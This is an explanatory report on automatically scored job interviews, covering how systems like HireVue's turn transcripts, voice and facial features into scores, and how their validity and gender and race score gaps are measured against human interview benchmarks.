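# Automatically scored video and open-ended interviews: validity and score differences by gender and race

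## What automatically scored interviews are and how their scores are judged

In an automated video interview, a job applicant records answers to set questions shown on a screen, without an interviewer, and software scores the recording. In a written version, the applicant types the answers. Employers mostly use these interviews early in hiring, when there are far more applications than recruiters have time for, and the scores help decide who gets to meet a person. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, reported growing interest among Fortune 500 companies and a backlash over possible bias.

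An employer would want to know whether people who score well go on to do the job well, and whether scores differ between men and women or among applicants of different races. Psychologists studied both questions for ordinary interviews long before software scored them, and their work produced definitions, statistical tests, and a figure for how well human interviewers do.

### From question to shortlist

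HireVue, a Utah company that sells video interviewing, built a system to assess applicants for jobs such as answering phones at a healthcare company's call center. Its staff describe the system in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a paper by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues. The process starts with a job analysis, a study of what the work demands. The employer then uses the analysis to choose competencies, which are work-related qualities such as adaptability or problem solving, and a question to bring out each one. These interviews typically have five or six questions. Applicants generally get three minutes to answer each one and use about a minute and three quarters.

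The sample question for adaptability asks applicants to describe a substantial change during a project or school assignment, how they adapted and how it turned out. The question is structured, meaning that every applicant gets the same job-related question and raters judge all the answers by the same standard. Structured questions can be about past behavior, like this one, or situational, about what the applicant would do in a hypothetical case. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses what to ask as the conversation unfolds, so two candidates may not answer any of the same questions.

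Once the applicant has finished, a speech recognition program transcribes the recording. Its mistakes are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words the program substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says 200 words and the program gets ten wrong, drops four and adds two, the rate is 8%. Software then takes measurements from the transcript (verbal features) and, in some systems, from the sound of the voice (paraverbal features) and the picture (visual features). HireVue's system uses only the words. A statistical model converts the measurements into a score for each competency. The call center version had four questions. The software scored each answer for communication and for the competency its question was meant to measure, averaged the four communication scores, and combined the five competency scores into one number.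 An employer can rank applicants by that number or shortlist those who score above a cutoff.

In most systems, trained raters score a large set of recorded answers, and the developers fit a model to reproduce their ratings. The raters use a behaviorally anchored rating scale, with examples of weak, middling and strong answers at its points, so that a 4 from one rater means roughly the same as a 4 from another. For HireVue's fifteen competencies, two psychologists drafted the 216 statements, and groups of three to five others reviewed them. The scale has five points, from "Novice" to "Expert". A language-model scorer, which is a large language model given a transcript and a rating guide, can score answers without being fitted to human ratings.

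Some software scores interviews, some conducts them, and some does both. An AI interviewer asks questions by voice or text and may choose follow-ups based on the applicant's answers, but a recruiter can still do all the scoring. Evidence about how well software does one job doesn't carry over to the other, since a pleasant AI interviewer that asks probing questions could still be paired with a poor scoring model. Follow-up questions also make interviews somewhat less structured, because different applicants may get different questions.

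### Reliability and validity

Scores from software have to meet the same professional requirements as any other scores. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study work, publishes a set of *Principles* for validating hiring procedures. SIOP (2024) wrote in a statement on artificial intelligence that these apply to every selection procedure, including those that use AI and machine learning. In a statement hosted by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, SIOP lists the development of AI-based assessments, their statistical properties and their operational use among its concerns. In practice, a vendor should give an employer several kinds of evidence.

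Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the scores that the same people receive on two occasions. Suppose a hundred applicants sit an interview in March and again in April. If they come out in nearly the same order with similar gaps between them, the correlation is close to 1. If their April scores are unrelated to their March scores, it is near 0, and neither set of scores is a sound basis for a hiring decision. Human interviews have low test-retest reliability. Liff and colleagues cite earlier research that found correlations of only .26 to .30 between in-person interviews held a year apart. Some of that instability comes from applicants, who give different answers the second time, and some comes from interviewers. The same paper cites a finding that agreement between two raters, called interrater reliability, is much higher when they sit on one panel (.74) than when each holds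 a separate interview (.44). A fixed scoring model returns the same score for the same input, so it removes the variation that comes from interviewers but not the variation that comes from applicants.

Convergent validity is the correlation between machine scores and another measure of the same quality, usually human ratings of the same answers. If raters and software both score answers for problem solving and their scores correlate at .70, the two sets of scores share about half of their variance (.70 squared is .49). It also helps to check whether the software's problem-solving scores correlate just as strongly with human ratings of teamwork, because if they do, they probably reflect a general impression of the speaker.

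Employers care most about criterion-related validity, the correlation between interview scores and job performance. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants, hires some of them, and collects supervisors' ratings or sales figures months later. In a concurrent study, current employees take the interview and researchers compare their scores with their current performance. Concurrent studies are quicker, but employees have less at stake in their answers than applicants do.

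Most published results for automated interviews are convergent evidence, which doesn't show that the scores predict job performance. Suppose software scores correlate .70 with human ratings, and those ratings correlate .32 with performance. If the software picks up nothing about performance beyond what it shares with the raters, and its own errors are unrelated to performance, its scores should correlate about .22 with performance (.70 × .32). Those conditions may not hold, and the two correlations alone would allow any value from −.45 to .90. The extremes are implausible, but a value moderately below .22 is not. For example, raters may favor fluent speakers in a job where fluency hardly matters, and a model trained to reproduce their ratings could give fluency even more weight. Ruling this out requires comparing the software's scores with job performance.

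### How well human interviewers predict performance

The standard reference point is *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies. It estimated the average correlation between structured interview scores and job performance at .32 before correction and .42 after. For unstructured interviews, the figures were .13 and .19. Structured interviews ranked first among the hiring methods compared, ahead of job knowledge tests (.40) and cognitive ability tests (.31). The older consensus estimate for cognitive ability tests was .51.

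A correlation of .32 is useful but quite modest. If scores and performance are both normally distributed, someone in the top half of interview scores has about a 60% chance of being in the top half of performers, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of .42, the chance is about 64%.

The step from .32 to .42 comes almost entirely from one correction, for unreliable performance ratings. Supervisors disagree about the same employee, and that disagreement is noise which drags down any correlation with their ratings. To estimate what the correlation would be with a noise-free measure of performance, researchers divide by the square root of the ratings' interrater reliability. Sackett and colleagues mostly used a reliability of .60, and .32 divided by √.60 is .41. (Pooling the separate studies and adding one small further correction accounts for the rest.)

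*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) has since revised that reliability figure. It pooled 132 samples and found a reliability of .65 overall, .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for other jobs, and it advises researchers to use the figure that fits the job. With these figures, the same correction raises .32 to roughly .42 for managers and .39 for everyone else. The newer estimates therefore slightly lower the corrected benchmark for most jobs, while the uncorrected benchmark stays at .32.

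The second correction, for range restriction, caused the bigger upheaval. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on their interview scores and then checks the scores against performance. The spread of scores among those hired is only about 60% of the spread among all applicants. The correlation among those hired therefore understates how well the interview predicts performance among all applicants. In this case, it is right to correct the correlation by multiplying it by up to 1/.60, or 1.67.

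Most validation studies, however, test current employees, whom the employer hired by some other method, so their interview scores have lost very little of their spread. Sackett and colleagues calculated that even if the old method correlates at .50 with the new interview and the employer hired only the top 30% on the old method, the interview scores keep .90 of their original spread. The correction for this lost spread should then be about 10%, and usually less.

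Earlier meta-analysts had taken large correction factors from the few studies that reported one and applied them to all the others. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, analyzed 245 correlations covering 86,311 people, but had the figures needed for a correction for only 14 of them. Their average correction factor of 1.47 raised the validity of structured interviews from .37 to .51, which textbooks went on to repeat. A 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues reached .70, partly by assuming that employers in the concurrent studies had originally hired one applicant in twenty. Sackett and colleagues found no basis for that assumption. They left a correlation uncorrected when the facts needed for a sound correction were missing, and accepted that the result might be slightly low.

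Other meta-analysts have objected to that rule, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett and colleagues, 2023) reviews the early reactions. At least for interviews, the dispute affects the validity estimate less than one might expect. When the 2022 paper corrected for the largest amount of indirect range restriction its authors considered plausible, the estimate for structured interviews rose from .42 to .45. Also assuming a lower reliability for performance ratings (.52) raised it to .48.

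The variation around the average probably matters more. True validity varies across settings with a standard deviation of .19, so about one structured interview in ten should fall below .18 even after correction. A single employer's study also has sampling error. If 200 employees yield a correlation of .20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .07 to .33, so the study can't show whether the method does worse than the human average of .32 or just as well. An uncorrected correlation for a machine should be compared with that uncorrected .32, not with the corrected .42. Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), in *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, have since analyzed interview validity separately for each quality that interviews measure, which is closer to how automated systems report their scores.

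### Measuring differences between groups

Researchers usually express a gap between two groups as Cohen's d, the difference between their means in standard deviations. In this report, a negative d means the named group scores below the reference group, which is White applicants for race and men for gender. If men average 70 on an interview, women average 68, and the standard deviation within each group is 10, d for women is −0.2. The groups still overlap heavily, with 42% of the women scoring above the men's average.

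Sackett and colleagues report a Black–White difference of 0.23 for human structured interviews (−0.23 with the sign used here) and 0.79 for cognitive ability tests. In *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy highlight structured interviews' combination of high average validity and a comparatively small racial gap. Sackett and colleagues' 2022 paper includes only Black–White gaps, because researchers have studied that comparison for more hiring methods than any other, so it provides no matching benchmark for gender.

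Employers and courts tend to look at pass rates instead. The adverse impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 20% of White applicants and 15% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is .75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below .80 is a warning of discrimination, but only a warning. Booth and colleagues note that clearly different hiring rates may count in US law as initial evidence of discrimination, which the employer can then answer. The ratio also varies a lot by chance in small samples. With 100 applicants in each group, the difference between 20 passes and 15 is smaller than its standard error.

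Cohen's d and the ratio are tied together by the cutoff. Assume that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and measure them in standard deviations from the reference group's mean. If a share p of the reference group passes, the cutoff c is the point with p of the normal curve above it. The other group's mean sits at d, so its members have to score c − d above their own mean to pass. Writing Φ for the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point:

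adverse impact ratio = [1 − Φ(c − d)] / p

If 20% of the reference group passes, the cutoff c is 0.84 standard deviations above that group's mean. When d = −0.2, the same cutoff is 1.04 standard deviations above the other group's mean, so 14.9% of that group passes and the ratio of the pass rates is .149/.20 = .74. The table gives the ratio for other gaps and cutoffs, including the human structured-interview gap of −0.23.

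| Reference group passing | d = −0.1 | d = −0.2 | d = −0.23 | d = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .92 | .84 | .82 | .62 |
| 20% | .87 | .74 | .71 | .45 |
| 10% | .84 | .69 | .65 | .37 |

The same scores can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule at one employer and fail it at another that passes a smaller share of applicants. Used alone, the human structured interview meets the .80 ratio when half of the White applicants pass, but not when a fifth do. At a 20% pass rate, the largest d that satisfies the rule is about 0.15. If a vendor reports a "small" d without a cutoff, an employer can't tell whether the scores would satisfy the rule. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) models combinations of six hiring methods and finds that even an employer that combines the interview with other methods has to give up some validity to reach a ratio of .80.

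### Score differences and bias

According to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a long-running US reference for test makers, a difference in scores between groups is not in itself bias, but it is a reason to look harder for bias. Booth and colleagues illustrate the first point with a tape measure, which is working properly when it finds that men are taller on average than women.

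Measurement bias is systematic error that makes one group's scores too high, too low, or less accurate. For example, scores are biased against people with a particular accent if a speech recognition program regularly mistranscribes them and they score lower as a result than applicants who give equally good answers. Booth and colleagues attribute such errors either to contamination, where the score reflects something irrelevant, or to deficiency, where it omits something relevant.

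One check is whether machine scores track human ratings equally well in each group. Another is whether the difference between groups is the same size in the machine scores as in the human ratings. If the standardized difference (d) is −0.1 in the human ratings and −0.3 in the machine scores, the software has widened it. Both checks assume the human ratings are correct, so a model that reproduces the raters' prejudices will pass them.

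Predictive bias is a difference between groups in the job performance that goes with the same score. The usual test for it carries the name of T. Anne Cleary, who applied it to college admissions in 1968. The researcher fits a regression to people whose scores and performance are both known:

performance = a + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group)

Here group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other. The researcher first checks whether b₃ differs from zero. If it does, the regression line is steeper in one group than in the other. If it doesn't, the lines are parallel, and b₂ is the difference in their heights. When both are zero, one line fits both groups, and the test finds no predictive bias.

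Suppose women who score 60 later earn an average performance rating of 3.6, while men with the same score earn 3.2. A single regression line for both groups would predict about 3.4, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. A common cutoff would then reject some women who would have outperformed men just above it. This predictive bias can occur even when women and men have the same average score. A large score gap can also occur without predictive bias, if the groups' performance differs by the amount the scores predict.

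The test has weaknesses that matter for small studies of new software. With 160 White and 40 Black employees, b₂ has to reach about a third of a standard deviation of performance before it is statistically significant, so a finding of "no bias" may mean only that the study was small. Unreliable scores also shift the regression lines on their own. Suppose two groups truly differ by half a standard deviation in a competency that predicts performance identically in both. If the interview measures that competency with a reliability of .70, then among people with the same score, members of the lower group will truly be about 0.15 standard deviations lower on average, because more of their high scores are due to luck. The regression then shows the interview overpredicting their performance, though nobody has treated them differently. The test also assumes that supervisors' ratings are accurate.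 If supervisors rate one group unfairly low and the interview score does the same, the two errors can cancel, and the regression shows no bias.

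## The words, voice and facial features that scoring models use

The features that software measures in a recorded answer limit which skills a score can reflect. They also determine how much information about an applicant's gender, race or first language enters the calculation, even when developers don't use those facts as inputs.

*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) used words, voice and face together to score personality traits in mock interviews, which volunteers record for research. *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) took similar measurements from mock interviews with 262 men and 262 women and tested how well each type of measurement predicts the speaker's gender. The researchers trained models to guess gender and judged them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen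 woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. Random guessing would score .50. The models scored .73 from words, .79 from face and body movement, and .99 from voice. The researchers didn't run the same test for race or first language.

### Word counts and dictionaries

The simplest verbal features are word counts. In a "bag of words", each word in the vocabulary gets a column, each answer gets a row, and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in that answer. HireVue's version records only whether the word occurs, as a 1 or a 0. Both versions ignore word order, so developers often add columns for two-word phrases. Hickman and colleagues also joined "not" and "never" to the word that followed, reduced words to their stems, and dropped any word or phrase that appeared in fewer than 2% of interviews.

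The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) uses dictionaries to count words in categories such as anxiety, negative emotion and assent ("agree", "OK", "yes"). Hickman and colleagues used 70 of these dictionaries. Category counts seem to be more stable between interviews than counts of single words, probably because an applicant who tells a different story the second time still uses similar types of words. In an earlier version of the Hickman paper, which used only LIWC for the verbal features, the models of interviewer-rated personality had an average test-retest reliability of about .58. The average was .50 after the team added single words and phrases.

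Some of the weights make intuitive sense. In all three of the team's samples, the model for conscientiousness gave positive weights to the number of words and the share of words longer than six letters, and a negative weight to assent words. Phrases containing "help" raised agreeableness scores. Someone who gives a long, specific answer may well have more relevant experience to describe. But more fluent speakers also give longer answers, so an applicant answering in a second language could lose points on both word count and word length even if their example is equally good.

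Word counts also leave out context. Liff and colleagues note that a bag of words treats "hard" as the same word whether it means rigid or difficult. They give a similar reason for not relying on sentiment dictionaries. An applicant who describes calming an angry customer will use negative words, and the software may not be able to distinguish the customer's anger from the applicant's. They also cite studies in which researchers inferred people's age, gender, race and education from their word use. Any speech recognition errors caused by an applicant's accent also affect the counts.

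### Contextual embeddings

An embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Older methods gave each word one fixed list. BERT, a language model from Google, and its successor RoBERTa compute a new list for each word from the sentence around it. In Liff and colleagues' example, "green" gets similar numbers in sentences about a green car and green grass, and different numbers in a sentence about a company's green initiative. Two applicants who describe the same solution in different words should therefore get similar features, which isn't possible with word counts.

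HireVue's models combine 768 numbers from RoBERTa with the word columns. The developers first trained RoBERTa further on interview transcripts to predict human ratings of communication, then used this adapted model to produce features for all fifteen competencies. Using the same model for all of them may be one reason the scores for different competencies correlate so strongly (.58 on average), although human interviewers' ratings of different qualities also tend to correlate.

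Embeddings are harder to inspect than words. A developer who finds "softball" among the heavily weighted words can ask whether it is relevant to the job. But the 768 numbers in an embedding have no names, and any of them may mix topic, style and dialect. Liff and colleagues list word embeddings among the features that can act as stand-ins for demographic group, which developers can detect only with statistical tests.

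### Pitch, pace and pauses

Both research teams measured voice with openSMILE, a program that extracts pitch, loudness and finer properties such as jitter and shimmer. Jitter is tiny irregularities in pitch, and shimmer is tiny irregularities in loudness. People hear high values of either as roughness. The number of loudness peaks per second indicates pace, and the length of unvoiced stretches indicates pauses. Booth and colleagues had 125 voice features per person.

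Voice could plausibly reflect composure or energy. Hickman and colleagues cite a study in which interviewees who described themselves as emotionally stable spoke faster and paused less, and another in which pace and variation in pitch and loudness influenced interviewers' judgments of personality. In their own extraversion models, loudness and pace had positive weights in every sample. Voice may also be linked to job performance. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020) cites a 1999 article by DeGroot and Motowidlo that deals with why vocal and visual cues can both sway interviewers and predict performance. A clear, lively voice is arguably part of the work in a call center, but it would be hard to defend as a requirement for a programmer.

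Voice reveals gender almost perfectly. Removing pitch wouldn't be enough, because shimmer and the coefficients that describe the sound spectrum also encode gender, as Booth and colleagues note in their paper on bias in affective computing. A second-language speaker who pauses to find a word and a nervous applicant who pauses to think of an example may produce the same measurement. HireVue's staff give the pronunciation of certain words as an example of a feature that could correlate with ethnicity.

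### Facial movement and head pose

Software describes expressions through facial action units, a numbered list of small muscle movements. In unit 12, for instance, the corners of the mouth rise in a smile. Hickman and colleagues used the program OpenFace to measure the intensity of 19 units, along with head rotation in three directions. They summarized each unit by its average, its spread and the shape of its distribution, and measured how similarly each pair of units behaved. Pairs matter because a genuine smile tends to involve the muscles around the eyes, while a posed one may move only the mouth. The team avoided software that labels whole expressions as emotions, since an applicant may be stressed but feel pressure to look calm.

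Little evidence supports using facial features to judge job skill. More variation in smiling raised extraversion scores in all three samples, and stretched, parted lips slightly lowered emotional stability scores. Facial and head features received 28% of the weight in the extraversion models but 9% in the conscientiousness models. For agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, words received 80% to 87%. These shares are only a rough guide, since a feature can get a large weight but add little accuracy. They also varied between samples, with words receiving from 17.5% to 60% of the weight in the extraversion models.

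In *Are automated video interviews smart enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) built models to score cognitive ability from mock interviews. They found that words predicted cognitive ability best and that voice and facial features added nothing, and they recommend using only words to score it.

Faces also create measurement problems that transcripts don't. Booth and colleagues note that facial recognition software tends to be less accurate for Black people than for White people, and that US law would bar a hiring system from using skin color to correct for this. Some visual features depend on the applicant's setup. One of the 250 that Booth's team used in its gender test was the size of the face on the screen, which changes with distance from the camera.

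Some newer systems don't use hand-picked measurements. Wang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *E-AVI*, trained a model that takes in video, sound and transcript together and writes time-stamped observations about each, which are used in scoring. Two people checked 870 of these observations against the recordings. They found full support for 90% of the observations about the transcript, but only 75% of those about the sound and 77% of those about the video.

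### What HireVue says it uses

HireVue once analyzed faces as well, but its later documents describe scoring from words. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), a company white paper, lists three types of input for a typical interview assessment: the transcribed words, features from the language model RoBERTa, and counts of parts of speech such as pronouns and adverbs. Applicants can answer by video or by audio alone. If confidence in a transcript is very low, the software returns an error instead of a score and flags the interview for human review.

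Liff and colleagues explain the decision to use only text by citing evidence that adding nonverbal behavior had widened group differences in earlier models and that some facial image models work less well on darker skin. They also expected applicants to object to having their expressions scored. These are the company's own accounts, and the white paper dates from 2021, so they don't establish what every HireVue product uses now, and they aren't evidence about other vendors.

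Voice and appearance can still affect a text-only model's scores. Accent can affect the transcript, and the raters whose judgments HireVue's models reproduce watched the videos.

### Training on human ratings

Fitting a model to human ratings means choosing a weight for each feature. HireVue hired thirty raters, trained them and had them practice for each competency, and had at least two of them rate each answer. It then fitted the model to the average of their ratings. For most competencies, the raters scored about 2,000 answers.

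Ordinary regression would pick the weights that bring the model's scores as close as possible to the ratings. That breaks down here because there are so many features: the example model in HireVue's white paper has 13,335. With more features than answers, ordinary regression can match every rating exactly, including the raters' mistakes, and then do badly with new applicants. Ridge regression avoids this by adding a charge for large weights. It picks the weights b that minimize

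Σᵢ (ratingᵢ − scoreᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

where scoreᵢ is a constant plus the sum of each feature of answer i times its weight. The first part is the error across all answers. The second part grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much that counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ increases, the weights shrink toward zero.

Weights with little evidence behind them shrink the most. In a model with a single 0-or-1 word column, 2,000 answers and λ = 25, a word that half of the applicants used keeps 95% of the weight that ordinary regression would give it. A word that only three applicants used keeps 11%, so three ratings that were high by chance can't turn a rare word into a strong predictor.

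Developers choose λ by cross-validation. Liff and colleagues split the answers into ten parts, fitted the model to nine, and used it to score the tenth. They repeated this until they had scored every part, then correlated all the scores with the ratings. Ridge regression did at least as well as two related methods. Hickman and colleagues used a stricter version, nested cross-validation, which chooses settings like λ without using the answers that later test the model. Using those answers can make the reported accuracy too high. Neither version shows how well a model would score answers to a new question if answers to the same questions appear in both the training and test parts.

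The table shows how a made-up model with four features scores two answers to a question about adapting to change. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the average answer, and an average answer gets 3.00 on the five-point scale.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant A | Points for A | Applicant B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.20 | +1.0 | +0.20 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
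| Share of long words | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| Words about results | 0.30 | +1.5 | +0.45 | +1.5 | +0.45 |
| Assent words | −0.10 | +2.0 | −0.20 | +2.0 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 3.40 | | 2.90 |

Suppose both applicants handled the change equally well, but B is less fluent in English and tells the story in fewer, shorter words. B scores half a point lower, which could easily decide who makes a shortlist. That may be appropriate if the score is for communication in a job that requires good English, but if it is for adaptability, the gap reflects fluency instead.

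### Other ways to produce a score

The same equation can use sales figures or supervisors' evaluations as its target instead of human ratings. Leutner and colleagues say that HireVue's custom assessments predict outcomes such as sales or turnover directly, and that this works especially well when many employees do similar tasks and the employer evaluates them consistently. They give the example of an assessment for sales representatives at a technology company, which correlated .42 with sales performance in an initial sample of 380 people.

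This approach avoids copying raters, but a few hundred employees is a small number for fitting thousands of weights, and the employer has performance data only for people it hired. Supervisors can be biased too. The highest correlation in the white paper, .49, was with "hiring outcomes" for flight attendants. This suggests the software could predict the airline's hiring decisions, but it doesn't show that the applicants the software favored did better work.

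A language-model scorer works from a rating guide and needs no fitted weights. Setting it up for a new question therefore takes little work, but nobody has estimated from data how much each part of an answer should count. Any associations between wording and social group that the model learned from its original training text may also affect the score.

Wang and colleagues' results show why the rating guide matters. They asked several general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to score answers without any interview-specific training. On a public set of interview videos with no written rating guide, where the prompt asked for twelve numbers, GPT-4o's scores correlated −.42 with the human ratings, meaning it tended to give higher scores to applicants whom people had rated lower. The best model trained on the ratings reached .54. On interviews with hotel employees in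 southern China, GPT-4o's correlation was .33, but the test portion included only about ten people. Both results provide little evidence of how a current model would do with a good rating guide.

### How group differences enter

For a model that adds up weighted features, the average gap between two groups has a simple form:

gap in scores = Σⱼ bⱼ × (gap in feature j)

A feature contributes to the score gap between groups only if the model gives it weight and the groups differ on it. In the made-up model above, if second-language speakers average half a standard deviation fewer words, word count alone lowers their average score by 0.10 points (0.20 × 0.5). Features can offset one another, so a model with a small overall gap may still contain several that favor one group.

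Biased ratings affect the weights. According to *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019), interviewers introduce bias when they collect or evaluate information unrelated to the job, such as sex, age, race or attractiveness. The paper found that developers had mostly responded with detailed rating guides, rater training and averages over several raters. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of individual quirks, but not of a prejudice that raters share. If every rater marks accented speech 0.3 points too low, the average is also 0.3 points too low. A varied group of raters helps, but HireVue's raters were 47% White, 40% Asian and 13% Hispanic, with no Black raters. *Better job application systems* calls for training data with unbiased, validated targets and for cues that applicants would find hard to fake.

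Biased ratings produce a gap only if the model uses features that differ between the groups, and leaving out gender or race doesn't remove those features. If raters favor men, any wording more common among men will tend to get a positive weight. But a feature that differs between groups can still be relevant to the job. Booth and colleagues give the example of a warehouse job that involves heavy lifting. Strength differs by sex, so a model that uses it will favor men, but the work requires it. An example in HireVue's white paper is easier to resolve, because words about thinking accounted for only 0.19% of one model's performance but 7% of its gender difference. The developers removed them.

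Unrepresentative training data can cause errors even when the ratings are fair. The ridge equation adds up errors over all answers, so a group that supplies 5% of the answers has little influence on the weights. If members of that group tend to show a skill in different words, the model will score them less accurately. Booth and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that judges applicants by tone of voice and nonverbal behavior and was trained only on White people. It would miss signs of competence that are common in other groups and rely on signs that are uncommon in them. Tools that run before the scoring model, such as speech recognition and face tracking, have their own training data and can introduce the same problem.

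Each feature added to a scoring model may capture more of the skill being assessed, but it may also add unrelated variation, some of which will differ by group. Booth and colleagues found that adding voice and facial features to words barely improved agreement with raters and worsened several measures of gender bias.

Group differences can also grow because a model's scores vary less than human ratings. When a regression model's scores correlate r with the ratings, their spread is only about r times that of the ratings. If the model reproduces the whole gap between two groups in points, the gap in standard deviations is larger by a factor of 1/r. In Booth and colleagues' paper on affective computing, women averaged 0.11 standard deviations above men in human ratings of hireability and 0.37 above them in the model's scores. The correlation between scores and ratings was .43, so the narrower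 spread could account for a gap of at most about 0.26 (0.11/.43). The rest must have come from something else, such as features tied to gender, or from chance. Rescaling the scores to widen their spread wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the ranking, which is all an employer uses to shortlist the top tenth.

### What copying human raters implies for validity

Multiplying the machine's correlation with raters by the raters' correlation with performance gives a first estimate of its validity. For Liff and colleagues' scores, which correlated .66 on average with their raters' judgments, the estimate is .21 (.66 × .32), about two-thirds of the human figure. To see what this product rule assumes, put everything in standard deviations and split the machine score into the part that the human rating predicts and a remainder:

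machine score = .66 × human rating + remainder

By construction, the remainder is uncorrelated with the human rating. The product rule holds only if the remainder is also unrelated to performance.

The assumption about the remainder is a strong one, and if it is wrong, the machine's validity may be higher than estimated. A human rating combines a part that raters would agree on with the errors of the particular people who rated that answer. The average ratings in HireVue's study had a reliability of .66. A model can't predict the random errors in ratings of new answers, so no model could be expected to correlate above about .81 (the square root of .66) with such ratings. The machine's correlation with the ratings was also .66, so its correlation with the part that raters agree on is .66/.81, or .81. Similarly, if ratings with this reliability correlate .32 with performance, the agreed part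 correlates .32/.81, or .39. The machine's correlation with performance would then be .81 times .39, or .32, the same as the human raters', because its imperfect agreement with them would come as much from their random errors as from its own shortcomings.

The product rule can also fail in the other direction. Suppose half of the variance in ratings comes from the substance of the answers and half from polish, the two are unrelated, and only substance matters for the job. A model that captured only polish and a model that captured only substance would each correlate .71 with the ratings, so agreement with the ratings would not distinguish them. Multiplying .71 by the ratings' correlation with performance (.32) predicts that both models would correlate .23 with performance, but the actual correlation would be zero for the polish model and .45 for the substance model.

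Leaving out voice and face could raise or lower validity. If raters respond to an attractive face or a deep voice that has no bearing on the work, a text-only model may drop some of that error, but it misses useful information if a clear voice helps with customers. When Liff and colleagues compared their scores with job performance at five employers, the average uncorrected correlation was .24. This is close to the .21 estimated with the product rule, but that estimate uses a value of .32 from other interviews with other raters, so the match doesn't show that the rule's assumption holds.

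## Mock-interview studies: agreement with human ratings

Volunteers in a mock interview will also fill in questionnaires, take tests and return for a second interview, which few job applicants would agree to do. Researchers have therefore used mock interviews to study questions that are hard to test in real hiring, such as whether people score similarly the second time and whether a model still works when the interview questions change.

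### Personality scores from 1,073 interviews

Hickman and colleagues scored three groups on the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality research uses (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). In the first, 324 workers from the task site Amazon Mechanical Turk spoke for about three minutes on loose prompts such as a personal experience or a dream job. In the second, 432 students introduced themselves and described a time they had led and a time they had worked well in a team. In the third, another 317 students answered five questions, each written to bring out one trait.

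At least three trained raters watched each interview and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire about the speaker. Most participants also described their own personality. The researchers trained one set of models to predict the raters' judgments and another to predict the self-descriptions.

The models trained on raters' judgments did much better. For new people from the same group, their scores correlated with the judgments at about .40 on average, compared with about .12 for the self-description models. In a harder test, the researchers applied each model to the other two groups, who had answered different questions. The average correlations were then .37 and .07.

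One likely reason is that raters and software both work from the recording, while people describe themselves from years of experience, little of which appears in an interview. The raters' descriptions also agreed little with the participants' own, correlating .33 for extraversion and only .09 for conscientiousness.

The test on other groups matters because some vendors train a model on one set of questions and then let employers write their own. Models trained on the students who talked about leadership and teamwork performed almost as well on new groups (.42 to .41), while models trained on the online workers dropped from .41 to .34. The online workers differed from the students in more than the questions they answered, so the study can't separate the effect of new questions from the effect of new people on that drop.

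To measure test-retest reliability, the team had another 99 students answer the same questions twice, about 16 days apart on average. The table shows this reliability for the models trained on raters' judgments, next to the models' agreement with raters in the groups used to develop them.

| Trait | Agreement with raters | Test-retest, same model | Test-retest, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
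| Extraversion | .65 | .70 | .66 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .65 | .53 |
| Openness | .35 | .52 | .31 |
| Agreeableness | .34 | .43 | .19 |
| Emotional stability | .27 | .23 | .05 |

The last column compares a score from one model at the first interview with a score from a model trained on a different group at the second. All of these models are meant to measure the same trait, so ideally it wouldn't matter which one an employer used. It hardly matters for extraversion, but for agreeableness and emotional stability, someone who scores near the top with one model could score almost anywhere with another.

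Test-retest reliability averaged .50 across the five traits. It was nearly as high (.46) for the self-description models, even though they had almost no validity. Their emotional stability scores were the most reliable of all (.76) but correlated only about .10 with how people in new groups described themselves. Those models were measuring something consistent about the way people talk other than the trait.

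The team wanted its models to do as well as a single human rater. Two raters of the same online worker agreed at about .46 on average, and several models reached that. This target is a little easy, because the researchers compared the models with the average of three or more raters, which is less noisy than one rater's score. The average of three raters had a reliability of .72, so another rater of the same quality should correlate about .58 with it (√(.46 × .72)). Only the extraversion models exceeded .58.

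The models also did not distinguish well between traits. The researchers took the models trained on students who were asked trait-specific questions and applied them to the other groups. Scores for different traits then correlated about .39 with one another, slightly more than they correlated with raters' judgments of the same trait (.36). An employer who bought five trait scores from such a model would get something closer to one general impression. Part of the reason may be that raters agreed least with one another about the students used to train these models.

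### Grades and test scores

As a first step toward measuring job performance, Hickman and colleagues compared the scores with students' self-reported grades and their results on the SAT and ACT, the US college admission tests. The 20 correlations between trait scores and college grades were close to zero, ranging from −.05 to .11, and none was statistically significant.

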